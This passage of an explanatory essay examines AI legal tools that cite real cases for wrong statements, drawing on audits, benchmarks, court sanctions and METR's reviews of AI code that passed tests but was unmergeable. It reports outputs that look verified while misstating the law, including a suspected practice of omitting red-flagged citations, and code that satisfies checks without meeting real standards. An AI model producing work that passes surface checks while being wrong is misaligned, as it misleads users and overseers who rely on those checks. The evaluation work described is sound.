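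| False premise | 22 | Find a case in which a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels. |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in this case? |

Graders first decided whether each answer was correct. Any false statement made it incorrect, even one that didn't matter to the question. If the answer was correct, they then checked its sources. Suppose a tool says that the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The answer is *grounded* if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right, and *ungrounded* if it cites nothing. It is *misgrounded* if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning.

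The researchers called an answer a *hallucination* if it was incorrect or misgrounded, accurate if it was correct and grounded, and incomplete if it was ungrounded or the tool refused to answer. The last row of the table is calculated from the others.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
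| Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | 21% | 44% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database. In the third row, Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI, but only because it so often failed to give a complete answer.

Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for mistakes. If every sentence had the same chance of containing an error, Lexis+ AI answers as long as Westlaw's would contain at least one about 26% of the time. Length could therefore explain roughly half the gap between the two tools' error rates.

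The tools were most accurate on trick questions based on false premises, and often corrected the premise. They hallucinated slightly more often on questions about a particular place or time, but hallucinations were also common on general research, including questions from the bar exam.

To test the grading, a fourth person who had seen only the written instructions regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77. That is substantial agreement, but two people who knew the law and followed the same instructions still disagreed on about one answer in seven.

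The hallucination rate is an upper limit on how often the tools misstated real law in response to these questions. The graders checked sources only for correct answers, so the incorrect answers group together misread cases, wrong dates and claims with no source. The rate could still understate how often the tools gave bad guidance, because an answer with no false statements counted as correct even if it left out something relevant. An answer that described *Delgado* accurately but never mentioned a later case about shop leases could have passed.

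### Real cases, wrong answers

In a trial run that didn't count toward the results, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about abortion law. It answered with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. But the answer cited a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned. LexisNexis's service for tracking later decisions gave *Reynolds* a positive symbol.

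A reader could look up *Reynolds*, confirm the citation and see that the case was still good law. Ms. Ortiz could make the same checks on *Delgado*, and the only other one she could make was to compare a quotation. The answer was wrong because it relied on how *Reynolds* described *Casey*, so the reader would also have to check *Casey* to find the error.

When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, with a citation number, a court and a date in January 2010. The case is real, but Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion. The opinion wasn't notable either, since the court never published it and only one decision outside the same dispute had cited it.

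The error probably happened because retrieval systems search for text that resembles the question. The short order in *Luther v. Locke* uses the word "judge" nine times, and the plaintiff's name was William Luther. The language model then wrote an answer about Judge Wilgarten from a document that didn't mention him. Someone who looked up the citation would find a real case, and would have to open the order to see who wrote it.

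Magesh and colleagues list 20 errors in detail, and none of them involves an invented case. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the decision that struck it down. Westlaw reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the U.S. Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which a state court cannot do. Westlaw also attributed a promise to the court in a case about the online game *Second Life*, when the defendant had made that promise to its users. The researchers chose these examples, so the list doesn't show how rare invented cases were.

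Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary for general readers, argues that a correct statement with the wrong source may do more harm than an invented case, because users could trust a source that looks authoritative. The experiments on irrelevant citations make this plausible, but the audit didn't test how readers reacted. The harm also depends on how the reader uses the statement. A lawyer may never notice the bad source if she only repeats the correct statement in conversation, but putting the source in a brief gives the other side something to attack.

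### Where the errors came from

The researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved, though not which passages the language model received. They compared these documents with the answers to work out what had gone wrong. The table shows how often each cause contributed to a hallucinated answer. A hallucination could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
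|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source didn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The reasoning was faulty | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The tool accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Finding the right source can itself take legal judgment. One question described a fatal plane crash and asked whether a court should grant the airline's motion to dismiss. The legal issue was negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI matched the question's wording instead and retrieved guides to motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

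Some cited sources also didn't apply because they came from the wrong court, concerned the wrong statute or were out of date. When asked about a deadline in bankruptcy court, Lexis+ AI described a case about a deadline in tax court. Ms. Ortiz's memo may contain a similar mistake.

Westlaw's searches often found useful documents, but the model misread them. Multiplying the shares in the table by each tool's hallucination rate suggests that faulty reasoning contributed to hallucinations in about 20% of all Westlaw's answers and 5% of Lexis+ AI's. These are probably the audit's closest estimates of how often the tools misread real law, although the faulty reasoning category also includes simple factual mistakes.

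In numerous answers, Westlaw stated a rule from an overruled or reversed case as current law, without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the product wrote its answer first and added citations afterwards, leaving out any case that Westlaw had red-flagged as bad law. If so, a reader could check every citation in such an answer and find no sign that the rule was no longer good law.

### What "hallucination-free" meant

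LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations." Thomson Reuters wrote that it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content, and one of its executives claimed that retrieval reduced them "to nearly zero." These claims conflict with the audit less than they seem to, because the companies used "hallucination" more narrowly. LexisNexis promised that its links led to real documents. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations, although another defined hallucinations as plausible answers that are completely false.

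Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could answer every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, and still count as hallucination-free by LexisNexis's standard. They also mention a user's 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025, so the product may not have met even this narrow standard.

The narrow promise protects lawyers from filing invented cases. But the better LexisNexis keeps it, the less a reader learns by testing it, as with the lookup tool in the earlier example. Even if a reader followed every link in a complete-looking Lexis+ AI answer, there would still be about a 21% chance that the answer contained a false statement or a claim that its cited source didn't support.

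LexisNexis responded to the audit with a press release, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024). In the headline, it claimed that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of the Thomson Reuters product. That is true if the product is Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, which answered 20% of questions accurately. But Ask Practical Law AI searched a much smaller collection, and the two products hallucinated about equally often. When LexisNexis launched a second version of Lexis+ AI in 2024, it said it was promising links free of hallucinations, "not perfection".

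Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to Westlaw's tool three times and granted it after they released their first results, so they tested Westlaw a month later than the other products.

The researchers wanted hard, realistic questions, because lawyers need research most when the law is unsettled or has just changed. They don't offer their figures as an estimate of how often lawyers get wrong answers in daily use. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* also points out that the audit came before LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw released CoCounsel in August 2025.

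### Later products compared with lawyers

Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, published a newer comparison in *VLAIR* (2025). In July 2025 it asked ChatGPT and three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) 200 research questions from law firms. Lawyers from an American firm answered the same questions and could use any tools except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

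The AI products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, according to Vals AI. The lawyers scored 71%, LawNext reported in *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

These scores include partial credit. Graders gave each answer up to three points, and an answer that reached the right conclusion with minor mistakes or omissions could still earn two. A product could therefore score 80% even if 60% of its answers had minor faults. In the earlier audit, a single false statement was enough to fail an answer, so the difference between Lexis+ AI's 65% and these scores is weak evidence of progress.

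Unlike the Stanford researchers, Vals AI also graded the choice of authority. Each question came with a reference answer that listed the sources a good lawyer would cite. An answer earned full marks if it included them, and fewer if its sources were real and relevant but weaker, such as a lower court's decision on a point that a higher court had also decided. With this method, a grader can score whether *Delgado* is the right case to rely on, which is one of the judgments in the table for Ms. Ortiz's memo. The method works only because lawyers had already made that kind of judgment when they wrote the reference answers, and other good lawyers might have chosen differently.

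The legal products averaged 76% for their sources and ChatGPT 70%, but both averaged 80% for accuracy. Vals AI attributes the better sources to specialized databases. With only four products, this is weak evidence that a database can improve an answer's citations without improving its conclusions. Sources and conclusions may still be related, since the lawyers scored below the AI products on both.

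An AI tool can misread a legal question before it cites anything. One question was whether a California law lets someone cancel a deal or claim triple damages if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker." The lawyers understood that it was about financial securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, in part because some answered it as a real estate question. Such an answer could cite real provisions of California real estate law, so checking that the provisions exist would not reveal the mistake.

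The lawyers made mistakes of this kind too. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, has power over nonprofits, they gave the general rule without explaining the exceptions and relied on a case that wasn't authoritative. They scored 18% on that question, while every AI product scored at least 80%. Overall, the AI products did better on 150 of the 200 questions. The lawyers did better on four of the ten question types, and Vals AI suggests that they were stronger on questions that needed context or judgment. They may also have lost points because short answers often left out part of the reference answer.

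The comparison doesn't update the results for Lexis or Westlaw. LawNext reports that neither company opted in, and that vLex, another large legal research company, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication. A vLex spokesperson said the test wasn't designed for enterprise tools. Companies could withdraw at any time before the results came out, so the published scores may favor products whose makers expected to do well. At least one participant was also a Vals AI customer. The questions specified which jurisdiction to search, so the products had one less chance to rely on the wrong law.

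### How often chatbots invent cases

People without a subscription to a legal research tool are more likely to use an ordinary chatbot, which may still invent cases. Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight versions of ChatGPT that had each been the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They based the requests on real court filings that contained AI errors, and checked more than 8,000 citations in the results.

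The early versions, built on GPT-3.5, invented about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. That increase is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI has since released newer models, so these figures don't measure how often its current models invent cases.

If each citation has the same independent chance of being fake, a memo with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one fake at the lower rate and a 74% chance at the higher rate. Fakes may cluster in certain documents, though, and then a smaller share of memos would contain one.

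The researchers counted a citation as invented if the case didn't exist or if its number belonged to a different case. They didn't count real cases that the model had misdescribed, so a model with a low rate could still misstate many cases. The GPT-4o models also cited more obscure cases than GPT-3.5 had. The median case that GPT-3.5 cited had over 500 citations, while the median for the GPT-4o models was as low as 105. Obscure cases may suit a client's situation better, but they take longer to check, and fewer readers will recognize a mistake about them.

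### Software that checks citations

To test citation checkers, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers used chatbots, and planted errors in half of them. The test also included 300 case summaries written by language models.

A checker's *recall* is the share of planted errors it finds, and its *precision* is the share of its warnings that are right. The *F1 score* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. The table compares GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 Anthropic model that ran in the company's own coding agent.

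| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented cases found | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched names and numbers found | 100% | 83.8% |
| Altered quotations found | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated holdings found | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page numbers found | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| All errors found (recall) | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Warnings that were right (precision) | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 score | 55.0% | 68.8% |

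For every 100 planted errors, GPT-5 found about 84 and raised about 122 false alarms. Claude found about 63 and raised about 20. A lawyer who could be penalized for a single fake might prefer GPT-5 despite the extra work of checking false alarms, while a court clerk who screens hundreds of briefs might prefer Claude.

False alarms would probably be a bigger problem in real briefs. About a quarter of the citations in the dataset contained an error, and GPT-5's results imply roughly 40 false alarms for every 100 correct citations. In a brief with 100 citations, only five of them wrong, GPT-5 would find about four of the errors and raise nearly 40 false alarms. This is a rough estimate because one citation can trigger several warnings. A lawyer who kept checking warnings and finding nothing wrong might come to rely less on the correct ones too, as people did in the experiment with eight gauges.

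Some of the false alarms came from gaps in the free database that the agents searched. GPT-5 flagged 25% of the genuine cases missing from it. Other apparent false alarms were correct. The agent found more than ten errors made by the people who wrote the briefs, such as a volume number of 216 that should have been 276, and the researchers added these to the answer key.

Errors that take more legal skill to recognize were not always harder for software to find. The researchers conclude that misstated holdings are the hardest type of error to detect, but five of the six systems they tested did worse on page numbers, which free databases often lack. The sixth did about equally badly on both.

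The result for misstated holdings may also overstate the checkers' accuracy. About 62% of those errors came from the 300 case summaries, 258 of which were wrong. A checker could have found all 258 by flagging every summary without reading any cases. The planted errors were also artificial, because a language model made them by falsifying accurate holdings. Mistakes like the one about *Casey*, where the cited case is good law but an older case behind it is the problem, may be harder to catch.

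Real briefs are also much longer than the excerpts. No excerpt cited more than 17 cases, while the longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000 citations. GPT-5 had 30 steps, such as a search or a look at part of an opinion, to check each excerpt, and it ran out of steps on 29.5% of them.

Even software that found all five types of error would report no problems with Ms. Ortiz's memo, as long as *Delgado* exists and the memo cites, quotes and describes it correctly.

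## What have courts done about real cases cited for things they do not say?

The best-known court decision on AI errors concerns cases that never existed. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, lawyers filed a document citing six cases that ChatGPT had made up. In 2023, the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm, according to MSBA's *NY Lawyers and Law Firm Sanctioned for Citing Fake Cases*. The lawyers had kept defending the cases after the other side pointed out that they didn't exist. The obvious lesson was to look up every case before citing it.

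Judges have sanctioned lawyers both for fabrications (an invented case, or an invented quotation from a real one) and for subtler inaccuracies, such as misstating the law in a real case. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that courts tend to distinguish between these two kinds of error, though there is no settled classification. Confirming that a case exists doesn't show whether a brief describes it accurately.

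### A correction that deleted the quotation marks

*Leiske v. Kidd* began as a dispute over advancement, which means paying people's legal fees while their case is ongoing. It came before Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles the state's corporate disputes. The judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, describes what happened next in her July 1 order, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026).

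On January 22, 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a brief they had revised with a generative AI tool. Five days later, the defendants told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and made-up statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyers admitted the next day that they had not verified the citations, attributed the failure to a paralegal's review, and filed a corrected brief.

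The correction removed the quotation marks from the false statements of law but kept the statements. For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a Delaware case from 2002, for the principle that fiduciaries "almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve." *Perconti* is a real case about using corporate funds for personal benefit, but Will found no trace of that principle in it.

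Deleting the quotation marks left the brief inaccurate and made this kind of error harder to find, because a word search can expose an invented quotation but not a false paraphrase.

The defendants objected that the new brief still misdescribed the cases. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that the authorities "are real" and supported the arguments. *Perconti* is real, but it did not support the argument. The lawyers also complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with them before going to the court, and accused the defendants of seeking a "litigation advantage." Will later answered that the duty to confer exists to settle disputes, and that lawyers have nothing to negotiate when one of them has given a court false citations.

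She decided the fee dispute in the plaintiffs' favor on February 2, but kept the issue of the errors open. In July, she ordered Richard Rollo, who had signed the brief, and his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, to explain why she should not sanction them. She asked who had entered the prompts, who had checked the citations and with what tools, and why Rollo had removed the quotation marks but kept the flawed statements. She also asked whether he had personally reviewed the opinions before filing the correction. The firm and Rollo apologized and asked her not to sanction them, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*.

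Will ruled on November 13. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He used it to help draft and condense arguments. He left checking the citations to a junior attorney and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself or rechecking the citations after their review.

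Will ordered Rollo, who had by then accepted full responsibility, to pay the court $2,500 of his own money. A firm normally shares responsibility for what its lawyers file, but she excused Rollo's. According to Brinsa, the firm had trained over 200 of its staff in AI ethics before Rollo filed the brief, and its policy was to have an experienced lawyer check whatever an AI tool produced. Will saw no point in sending Rollo on a course, because he had already taken several and helped lead the firm's own training.

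Rollo clearly knew what AI gets wrong, but that did not prevent the problem. The physicians who followed planted errors in ChatGPT's diagnoses had also taken a course on evaluating its output. A policy that requires review only helps if someone reads the cases, which takes time. Deleting punctuation takes a few minutes, and the plaintiffs' lawyers filed their correction within a day of the complaint.

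### Eight citations and two AI detectors

In January 2026, a federal judge in Philadelphia found similar errors while reviewing a motion to dismiss a trademark claim over hearing aids sold online. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*, Kearney (2026) identified eight citations where the case did not support the point, came from a jurisdiction whose law didn't apply, or did not contain the words quoted. Real cases could fit any of these descriptions, although Kearney also calls the citations "fake."

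The lead lawyer, from New York, told the court that a new law clerk had done the research with Lexis+ AI and Protégé, two LexisNexis products. If so, the errors came from someone using professional research tools, though the decision doesn't establish which tool produced which error. The lawyer had asked the clerk to "double confirm all of the citations" and took her word that she had. The local counsel, a Pennsylvania lawyer who had sworn to remain responsible for the filings, then signed the motion without reading the cases.

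After Kearney demanded an explanation, the clerk gave the lead lawyer a spreadsheet explaining each citation. The lawyer reported that at least two AI detectors had classified the explanations as "100%" AI-generated. Kearney noted that the lawyer never said in her response that she had opened the cases herself to see whether they supported the motion. Detector results can indicate whether AI wrote the explanations, but the court needed to know whether the explanations were right.

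The lead lawyer fired the clerk. Kearney thought training her would have been better, and ordered the lawyer to pay $4,000 to a legal program for small businesses. He did not fine the local lawyer, who had accepted responsibility and taken a course, but required him to send the decision to a local lawyers' association as a warning.

The local lawyer had argued that the motion was partly successful, and Kearney had in fact granted some of what it asked for. But he refused to treat this as an excuse, because his staff had to find and set aside the bad citations before they could consider the arguments. The plaintiffs in *Leiske* also won with a brief full of errors. A conclusion can be right even when the authorities cited for it are wrong, as in about half of the memos that failed the citation check in the earlier invented example.

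### Several signatures and no check

In *Lexos Media v. Overstock* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that five lawyers violated the rules by signing filings with "fabricated and misrepresented legal authority." Local counsel had not checked the citations because he noticed no sign of a problem.

When lawyers divide up the work, it can look as if several people have read a case that nobody has opened. Five signatures on a brief don't necessarily mean that five lawyers checked it, though a client might assume so. A lawyer who would have signed the brief whether it was good or bad adds no evidence by signing it. Goldman calls agreeing sources of this kind non-discriminating reflectors. In *Lifetime Well*, too, each lawyer relied on someone else, and in *Leiske* the lawyer who signed relied on two colleagues.

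In late 2025, a Chicago judge sanctioned a lawyer for the Chicago Housing Authority $10,000 and his firm $49,500 over a post-trial motion in a lead poisoning case. According to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, the motion misrepresented legal propositions in fourteen places, which the court called blatant fabrications. The motion also cited a case that did not exist, and the ABA Journal's headline, *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit*, mentions only that error. Lawyers who learn about AI from headlines like this may conclude that fake cases are the main thing to look for.

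The amounts don't show that judges consider misrepresentation worse than invention. Most of the money in the Chicago case covered the other side's legal fees, while Will and Kearney imposed modest penalties meant to deter. Lawyers' behavior afterwards also matters. Kearney fined the lawyer who waited for the court to find the errors but not the one who promptly accepted responsibility.

*Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a March 31 ruling against lawyers who blamed these errors partly on a law clerk, who they said had accidentally filed an earlier version of a brief. The lawyers had submitted several lists of corrections, but their opponents complained that errors remained. The court dismissed the lawyers' explanations as a "blame game" and held that lawyers must read the cases they cite.

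Brinsa describes an assistant U.S. attorney who gave the same excuse falsely. He filed a document with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings, then told the court he had filed a draft by mistake. He did not disclose that an AI platform had produced the errors. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had intentionally violated his duty of candor. Blaming the wrong draft, like deleting quotation marks, makes a misreading of the law look like a clerical error.

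### What a signature certifies

These rulings mostly rest on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, or on a state's version of it. Under the rule, anyone who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments are warranted by existing law or by a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law. A violation doesn't require bad faith. Kearney cites appeals court decisions holding that negligence is enough and that judges may sanction lawyers for what they should have known.

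An invented case fails this test because, as the judge in *Mata* wrote, a fake opinion "is not 'existing law.'" But the duty has always covered more than whether a case exists. In *Park v. Kim*, a 2024 decision that Kearney quotes, a federal appeals court held that lawyers must "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of, the legal authorities" they rely on. The court saw no other way to ensure that an argument has a basis in law. Other judges Kearney quotes have held that lawyers can't delegate this duty, and that a signature means the signer has personally applied their judgment.

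A year before *Leiske*, Will (2025) set out two of these checks in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc*. A man representing himself had filed a motion that cited some authorities for points they did not support. Will ordered him to disclose any AI use in later filings and to swear that a human had confirmed that each citation was accurate and that each authority "stands for the cited proposition." The first part of that oath covers page numbers, and the second would have covered *Perconti*.

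Courts have also begun to change their general rules. The Florida Supreme Court adopted an amendment in late May 2026, and UNC Law Library sees the change as a sign of how much work these errors create for court staff.

Lawyers also have duties about cases they leave out of a brief. The American Bar Association's model rules of professional conduct, which most states follow closely, require a lawyer to tell the court about controlling authority directly against the client, but only if the lawyer knows of it and the other side hasn't mentioned it.

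Suppose a lawyer turned Ms. Ortiz's memo into a court filing. As before, assume that everything it says about *Delgado* is accurate but that the rule may not cover shops.

| What the lawyer must do | Where the duty comes from | Would the filing pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure the case exists | Rule 11, as applied in *Mata* | Yes |
| Cite it accurately | The oath in *Archblock* | Yes |
| Make sure it supports the statement | The oath in *Archblock*; reading under *Park v. Kim* | Yes |
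| Make at least a nonfrivolous legal argument | Rule 11 | Probably |
| Disclose known controlling cases against the client | Professional conduct rules | Yes, if the lawyer never found the later case |

Rule 11 is lenient about the argument itself because courts often extend a rule from one situation to another, and they could not do so if lawyers risked a fine for asking. A lawyer may argue in good faith that a rule for apartments should also cover a bakery. If the judge disagrees, the client loses, but the lawyer has not violated Rule 11.

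A lawyer who never looks for later cases is in a weaker position, because Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry. Lawyers also owe their clients a duty of competence. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* argues that unreviewed AI work can breach this duty, along with the duties of candor, supervision and independent judgment. These duties address the memo's real weakness more directly. Anyone who opens *Perconti* can spot a false account of it, but a judge who sees only the brief will have trouble enforcing these duties, because poor judgment about which cases to use may look like ordinary advocacy.

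Ms. Ortiz has less protection than a lawyer's client. Nobody signed her memo, so no lawyer has certified it. If she copies it into her own filing, she certifies it herself, because Rule 11 also applies to people without lawyers.

### Why sanctions don't give an error rate

Courts are catching a lot of these errors. UIC Law Library counted more than 225 federal cases in the first three months of 2026. Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar, maintains a public database of court decisions worldwide in cases where AI produced false material. It separates fabricated authorities, false quotations and misrepresented authorities, but its entries may not reliably show how common each error is.

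That would work only if courts were equally likely to notice invented cases and misstatements of real ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 200 of 10,000 briefs written with AI cite an invented case and another 600 misstate a real one. Suppose also that judges and opposing lawyers notice 60% of the inventions but only 5% of the misstatements.

| | Invented case | Misstated real case |
|---|---|---|
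| Briefs with the error | 200 | 600 |
| Share that someone notices | 60% | 5% |
| Briefs that reach the database | 120 | 30 |
| Share of all briefs with errors | 25% | 75% |
| Share of the database | 80% | 20% |

Someone who studied only the database would conclude that invented cases were four times as common as misstated ones, when misstated cases were really three times as common as invented ones. If judges then read more of the cited opinions and noticed 20% of the misstatements, the number in the database would rise from 30 to 120, even though lawyers made no more mistakes than before.

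In *Lifetime Well*, the opposing lawyers had a strong incentive to attack the motion, but they flagged only one false quotation, while Kearney's chambers identified eight defective citations. Kearney added that there could be more, since he had listed only those apparent from the record. The lawyers may have noticed others and not mentioned them, but a false quotation is also the easiest of these errors to confirm with a search. In a California case mentioned in ABA Journal's *Artificial Intelligence & Robotics*, the opposing lawyer missed the errors and received no share of the sanction.

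Even when someone notices an error, they may not attribute it to AI. In a Puerto Rico case, also reported by ABA Journal, two lawyers filed motions with at least 55 defective citations and denied that AI was responsible. The judge disbelieved them because there were so many defects. A judge would have less reason to suspect AI if a brief misdescribed only one case, since lawyers overstated precedents long before chatbots existed. A citation to a nonexistent case is much harder to explain without AI. This is probably another reason misrepresentations are rarer in the database than in practice.

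Calculating a rate also requires knowing how many filings lawyers write with AI, and nobody knows that. Software that detects AI writing might help estimate the number, but as Brinsa points out, it addresses who wrote a document, not what the law is. To measure how often AI-assisted briefs misstate real cases, researchers would have to take a random sample of briefs and read the cases they cite, as the auditors of legal research tools did with the tools' answers.

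Researchers who use the database also have to decide which cases to include. An analysis published by Stanford CIS, an internet law center, began with 117 American cases involving lawyers. It excluded three, two because the litigants had represented themselves and one because it was a duplicate. It also left out cases that the database tagged as involving an expert witness, including *Concord v. Anthropic*.

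### A wrong citation to the right article

In that case, music publishers sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, over song lyrics. In 2025, the two sides were arguing about how large a sample of Claude's conversations the publishers should be able to examine. An Anthropic data scientist submitted a statement on the sample size, with a footnote citing an article in a statistics journal. The publishers objected that no article with the cited title and authors existed.

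The article existed. One of Anthropic's outside lawyers told the court that the data scientist had relied on it, and that the lawyers had given Claude a link to it and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. The lawyers' citation check missed the mistake. The judge struck part of the statement and counted the error against the credibility of the rest.

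A reader who checked only names and titles might have concluded that this source was invented, because a search for the title would have found nothing, even though the link led to the right article. The same reader would have trusted the citation to *Perconti*, because it is a real case, and only reading it would have shown that it did not support the brief.

The judge had good reason to doubt the lawyers' checking, since comparing the footnote with the linked page would have exposed the error. But the error was weaker evidence about the statistics, because the data scientist had already chosen the source, and the false title came later, when other people and a chatbot formatted the citation.

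## Does the same gap appear outside law?

Legal audits show how often AI output cites a real case alongside a wrong statement, but lawyers have no routine way to score the judgment in a memo. Programmers come closer to having one, because they regularly evaluate the same code both by automated tests and by the opinion of the person who will have to maintain it.

### Code that passes its tests

Someone who wants to change a shared software project submits a *pull request*, a set of proposed edits. A maintainer reads it and decides whether to merge it into the official version. Tests are small programs that run the new code and compare its results with the correct ones. They take little time and usually give everyone the same answer. The maintainer also considers whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions, and how hard it will be to change later.

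METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared whether an AI agent's code passed tests with whether it was ready to merge. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The people who originally did the work had written tests for it, which the agent never saw. Its code passed all of a task's tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests and decided that none could be merged as it was. By their rough estimate, those that passed the tests still needed an average of 26 minutes of work. The tasks had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours from scratch.

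| Problem | Failed the tests (11 pull requests) | Passed the tests (4 pull requests) |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| The agent wrote too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation is missing or substandard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| The code is wordy, fragile or hard to read | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was good evidence only that the main function worked. The earlier arithmetic predicts this when a check and the quality you care about have few causes in common. But only four pull requests passed, so changing the verdict on one would move a figure in the last column by 25 percentage points. Some of the problems, such as formatting, also don't take judgment to find, because software can detect them.

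In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three projects to review 296 pull requests by five AI models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that scores code with tests. METR mixed in 47 human pull requests that the projects had merged, and didn't tell the maintainers which pull requests were written by humans.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human code. They may have disagreed with whoever merged it, or standards may have changed since. METR treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its code accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI code that passed the tests. Maintainers' scores for the models averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, or 35 points without the adjustment. The adjustment is only fair if maintainers reject good AI code as often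 as good human code, which is hard to verify.

Some of the rejected code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Some broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* emphasizes these functional errors. They suggest that part of the gap comes from incomplete tests, because more thorough tests could have caught them. The rest depends on what maintainers consider good code.

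A failed test was nearly always a good reason to reject the code, while a pass left the odds about even. Maintainers also reviewed a few pull requests that had failed, covering 27 tasks, and found acceptable code for only one task. Tests are still better evidence about code than a citation lookup is about legal advice, because code that doesn't work can't be good, but a memo with a wrong page number can still give good advice.

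The gap looks wider when measured by task length. Judged by the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of success on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but judged by the maintainers, it had that chance only on tasks of about 8 minutes. METR warns that these estimates are less stable than its usual ones because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length.

The newest model in the comparison dates from 2025. Each model had one attempt, without the feedback most human programmers would get, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing code that maintainers would accept.

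### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

The same gap can appear in mathematics. A proof is either valid or not, but someone still has to decide what the question means, and that decision can be wrong even when the proof is valid.

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected in an online database. In early 2026, Google DeepMind reported on an attempt to solve 700 that the database listed as open (Feng et al., *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). An agent built on Gemini wrote the solutions, software screened them, and mathematicians graded those that remained.

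| Mathematicians' verdict | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the question as meant | 50 |
| Correct, and an answer to the question as meant | 13 |
| Total with a clear verdict | 200 |

63 of the 200 solutions were technically correct, but about four in five of those answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask.

A simpler, invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a problem asks for infinitely many pairs of whole numbers whose sum and product are both perfect squares. You could pair 2 with 2, 8 with 8, 18 with 18 and so on. Two eights add up to 16 and multiply to 64, both squares, and the pattern continues forever. The proof is correct, but whoever set the problem almost certainly wanted two different numbers, such as 9 and 16. That person is partly at fault for not saying so, and old problems copied from papers and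 letters often leave out conditions that seemed obvious at the time.

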